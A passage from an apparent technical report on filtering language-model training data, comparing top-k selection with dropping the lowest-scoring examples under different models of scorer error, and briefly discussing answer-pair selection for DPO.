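The filtering experiments give conflicting results on whether softening helps. It usually did for Wettig and colleagues, but *FIRE*, which scored text with four combined raters, found that plain top-k selection produced better models. *FIRE* attributes this to the combined rating already favouring a broad range of text, which left less variety for random sampling to restore. If so, a developer who has either combined different scorers or softened one may gain little from doing the other as well.

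### Dropping the worst or keeping only the best

A developer who doesn't trust the top of the ranking can use the scorer only to remove the lowest-scoring examples. The table compares both approaches under the two earlier models of scorer error: random error with the same variance as quality, and a defect that also lowers true quality.

| | Random error: average quality | Random error: average overrating | Defect: share of kept examples | Defect: average quality |
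|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the worst 10% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.1% | 0.16 |
| Drop the worst 50% | 0.56 | 0.56 | 2.0% | 0.73 |
| Keep the best 10% | 1.24 | 1.24 | 9.5% | 1.35 |
| Keep the best 1% | 1.88 | 1.88 | 63% | −0.40 |

Strict selection works best against random error but can do great harm when the defect is present. Dropping only the lowest-scoring 10% can't do such harm, because no type of example can become more than 1.11 times as common. But it keeps every defective example and improves the average only slightly.

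Dropping the worst examples is more vulnerable to the opposite error, when the scorer underrates good text. Suppose the scorer underrates 1% of the pool by 3 standard deviations, perhaps because the text is in an unfamiliar dialect. Dropping the worst 10% of the pool would then remove 95% of that text, and keeping only the best 10% would remove practically all of it. An audit should therefore include the lowest-scoring band, where the judges look for good examples that the filter would remove.

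For quality classifiers, pretraining experiments by Nait Saada and colleagues give some support to the gentler approach. There is less direct evidence for preference scorers. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. A common recipe samples about five answers to each prompt and pairs the answers with the highest and lowest reward scores. Drawing more samples makes the scores in each pair more extreme, but it did not improve the trained models.
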